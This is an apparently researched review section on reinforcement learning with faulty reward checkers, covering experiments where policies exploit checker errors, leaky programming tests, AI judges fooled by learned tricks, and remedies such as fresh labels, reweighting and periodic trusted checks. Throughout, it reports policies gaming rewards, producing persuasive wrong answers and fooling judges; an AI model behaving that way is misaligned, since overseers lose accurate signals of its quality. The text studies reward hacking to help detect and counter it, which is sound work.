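Automatic checkers allow a cleaner experiment because researchers can choose the errors and compare every judgment with the truth. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two models, with 1.7 and 7 billion parameters, on arithmetic problems. They made the checker err either at random or whenever an answer had a particular property.

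Random errors mostly slowed learning, as Rad and colleagues' analysis predicts. Systematic rejection of some correct answers also only delayed learning, because the policy learned to avoid whatever caused the rejection. The policy learned to do this even when the checker initially rejected almost every correct answer.

When the checker systematically approved wrong answers, accuracy improved in some runs and then stalled below its normal level, while in others it collapsed. Gupta and Joshi report that the worst case ended at 0.6 percent accuracy, compared with 85.6 percent with a perfect checker.

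In one of the runs that stalled, f was close to 1 by about step 50 of 500. By then the checker approved nearly everything, so its Youden index J was close to zero and the policy learned almost nothing from its verdicts. Rad and colleagues' rule about the sign of J still describes each moment of training, but a developer can't apply it to a J measured at the start.

The initial f also predicted the outcome poorly. Egashira and colleagues compared two checkers, the stricter of which approved only some of the wrong answers that the other approved. The stricter checker started with a lower f but led to worse results, because all of its errors pushed the policy in the same direction.

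The outcome depended mainly on how often the model showed the behavior that the checker wrongly rewarded before training, and on whether that behavior tended to accompany correct answers. Common behaviors caused collapse if they accompanied wrong answers and usually caused a plateau if they accompanied correct ones. Rare behaviors that accompanied wrong answers tended to disappear before the policy could exploit them.

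### Errors that were already in the tests

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied naturally occurring mistakes. A widely used set of short programming tasks has about three tests per task, and some wrong programs pass them all. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 of these tasks, using either the original tests or about 100 extra tests per task as the reward, with five runs of 400 steps for each. Zhang preregistered the main comparison.

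The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, but the models trained with and without the extra tests were almost equally accurate on new tasks. The model trained with the extra tests scored 0.20 points higher, with a 90 percent interval from −0.42 to 0.74, well inside the registered margin of 1.5 points. The share of rewarded programs that were wrongly approved didn't grow during training.

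Two other small models also showed no sign of growth over 800 steps. The evidence for one of them is weak, because the test would probably have missed a rise of about four points.

These errors probably did little damage because each was specific to one task. A wrong program that passed one task's tests was no help on another. The untrained models already wrote many of the same wrong programs, and Zhang found no sign that the models had learned a general way to pass weak tests during training. Wrong programs that passed also received no more reward than correct ones, so the policy had no incentive to favor them.

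Some of the apparent errors weren't errors. Zhang examined all 2,821 programs from the main experiment that had passed the original tests but failed the extra ones, which are the reference labels. About 48 percent of these programs were wrong. Most of the others had failed because of problems with the extra tests.

Because the errors kept occurring on the same tasks, Zhang could predict where they would occur. Before training, the model wrote 16 programs for each task. Zhang took the programs that passed the original tests and calculated the share that failed the extra tests. Each task's share had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the share of its rewarded programs that were wrongly approved during training. Repairing the tests for the worst 18 of the 250 tasks would remove about half of the wrongly approved programs.

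A developer could look for topics on which supervisors are unreliable in the same way, but the prediction would hold only if the supervisors' errors also recur on particular items.

### From automatic checkers to people

Like other automatic checkers, a reward model gives the same answer the same score every time, so results on checkers should apply fairly well to its errors. They apply to human error rates only when the answers that the reward model wrongly scores highly also fool people. If the policy learns to produce gibberish that scores well, for example, supervisors will reject it, and their f will not rise.

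Zhang's reassuring result seems the least likely to carry over. Faulty programs are specific to their tasks, but an assertive tone misled Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers, and a policy could presumably learn to use that tone on any topic. Errors caused by tone look more like the ones that Egashira and colleagues added, although those were much simpler than human judgment and applied without exception.

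AI judges lie somewhere between a set of tests and a person. Gupta and Joshi describe one that checked answers without an answer key. Its f rose from 0.32 to 0.83 as stronger models wrote the answers, even though none of them had trained against it. In their survey's example of policies trained on AI judges' medical ratings, the share of newly awarded credit that was undeserved grew from 39 to 65 percent during training with a weak judge, but showed no such trend with a strong one.

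Supervisors may do better than a fixed checker because they can notice recurring tricks. One experiment in the survey gives a rough idea of how much this might help. Training an AI judge to recognize tricks cut the average number of wrong approvals during policy training from 655 to 42 and eliminated the collapses they had caused. Another search then found new tricks that fooled the retrained judge 9 to 31 percent of the time.

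There is little evidence on human judges. Wen and colleagues measured human error rates after training, but in an unusual setup, and the better-controlled experiments used no human judges. It is reasonable to expect f to rise when a policy trains on human labels, but no one yet knows by how much in an ordinary training run.

### Fresh samples from the current policy

The most direct remedy is to check new answers. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring a checker's error rates on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training. If the developer in the example obtained reference labels for 400 random answers from the trained policy, about 160 of the answers would be wrong. The new estimate of f would be about 0.35 with a standard error of 0.04, which is precise enough to show that the old estimate of 0.15 is out of date.

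With the same checks, the difference estimator would give the right average for the trained policy, whatever changed during training. But f gets harder to estimate as the policy improves. If the policy were right 95 percent of the time, only about 20 of 400 checked answers would be wrong, and the standard error of f would be about 0.11.

The new comparisons that developers already buy as their models change can't replace these checks, because they contain the supervisors' errors too.

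If f is close to 1 by step 50, as it was in one run, checking only at the start and end would reveal the problem only after training was over. Checking 400 answers every 50 steps would take 4,000 reference labels over 500 steps.

An up-to-date f corrects the developer's estimate of quality, but it doesn't remove the policy's incentive to be persuasive. In the example, f is now 0.35 and m is 0.1, so J = 0.55. Correcting the rewards with these rates increases the lead of persuasive wrong answers over other wrong ones from 0.5 to 0.5 / 0.55 = 0.91. Using the old f would have increased it only to 0.67. To remove the lead, the developer would need separate error rates for the two kinds of answer.

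### Reweighting old data

Old checks can also describe the new policy if the developer weights them by how much more common each answer has become. In the example, persuasive answers grew from 10 to 50 percent of the wrong ones, so each now counts 5 times. The others shrank from 90 to 50 percent, so each counts 0.56 times. Of 160 wrong answers in the old sample, 16 are persuasive and 144 are not, and the reweighted rate is

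f = (16 × 5 × 0.6 + 144 × 0.56 × 0.1) / (16 × 5 + 144 × 0.56) = 0.35

Reweighting gives the correct rate without any new checks. The standard error is about 0.06, compared with 0.04 for a fresh sample, because half of the estimate now depends on 16 answers. Reweighting also can't account for kinds of answer that the old sample missed.

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, apply this idea to the reward model. A reward model learns from answers that an early policy wrote, so it can become inaccurate as the policy changes. They weight each labeled pair by

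(new probability of A × new probability of B) / (old probability of A × old probability of B)

and retrain the reward model. Then they continue policy training, with the current policy as the new reference for the drift penalty. The policies supply these probabilities, so nobody has to decide which answers are persuasive. The method also needs no new labels. The alternative they mention, fresh human comparisons, would be slow and expensive.

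On a summarization task, the method raised a 1-billion-parameter model's win rate against reference summaries from 62.9 to 73.6 percent. Gains on a chatbot task were smaller, at 3 to 4 points. A separate comparison on summarization, with one run per method, shows where the gain came from.

| Method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 59.6% |
| New reference for the drift penalty only | 67.5% |
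| Full method, two stages | 68.6% |
| Full method, three stages | 71.7% |

Moving the reference accounts for about two-thirds of the improvement. The reweighting was also extremely mild. Because such weights vary enormously, Ackermann and colleagues raised them to the power 0.001, so a pair that had become a million times more probable would count at most 1.4 percent more than before. The weights therefore probably don't explain much of the improvement.

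The experiment also doesn't test whether reweighting corrects human error. In the main experiments, a larger reward model supplied the training labels and determined which summaries won, so the labels were right by definition. If human labels favor persuasive wrong answers, weighting those answers more heavily will make the reward model imitate the supervisors' mistake more accurately. Reweighting corrects f in the example because it uses reference labels.

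### Periodic trusted checks

A developer can also use trusted verdicts as rewards during training. Egashira and colleagues replaced their faulty checker with a perfect one on some training steps. Using the perfect checker on every tenth step turned most plateaus into delays but only slowed a collapse. Using it on every second step prevented the collapse.

In most cases the policy kept the behavior that fooled the faulty checker but learned to combine it with correct work, and that checker's f still rose to 1. Since the checker then approved everything, nearly all further improvement came from the trusted steps.

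Having people provide the reference labels would be expensive. Each step in the experiment used 256 answers, so over 500 steps, checking every tenth step would take 12,800 labels and checking every second step would take 64,000. The method also needs tasks that someone can judge reliably.

Choosing carefully which problems to check may reduce the number of checks needed. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment on policies trained on their own self-generated rewards. Trusted labels for 20 percent of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers targeted particular problems, but not when they chose problems at random. Random selection is still safer for measuring error rates, so a developer who wants to both steer training and measure f may need two sets of checks.
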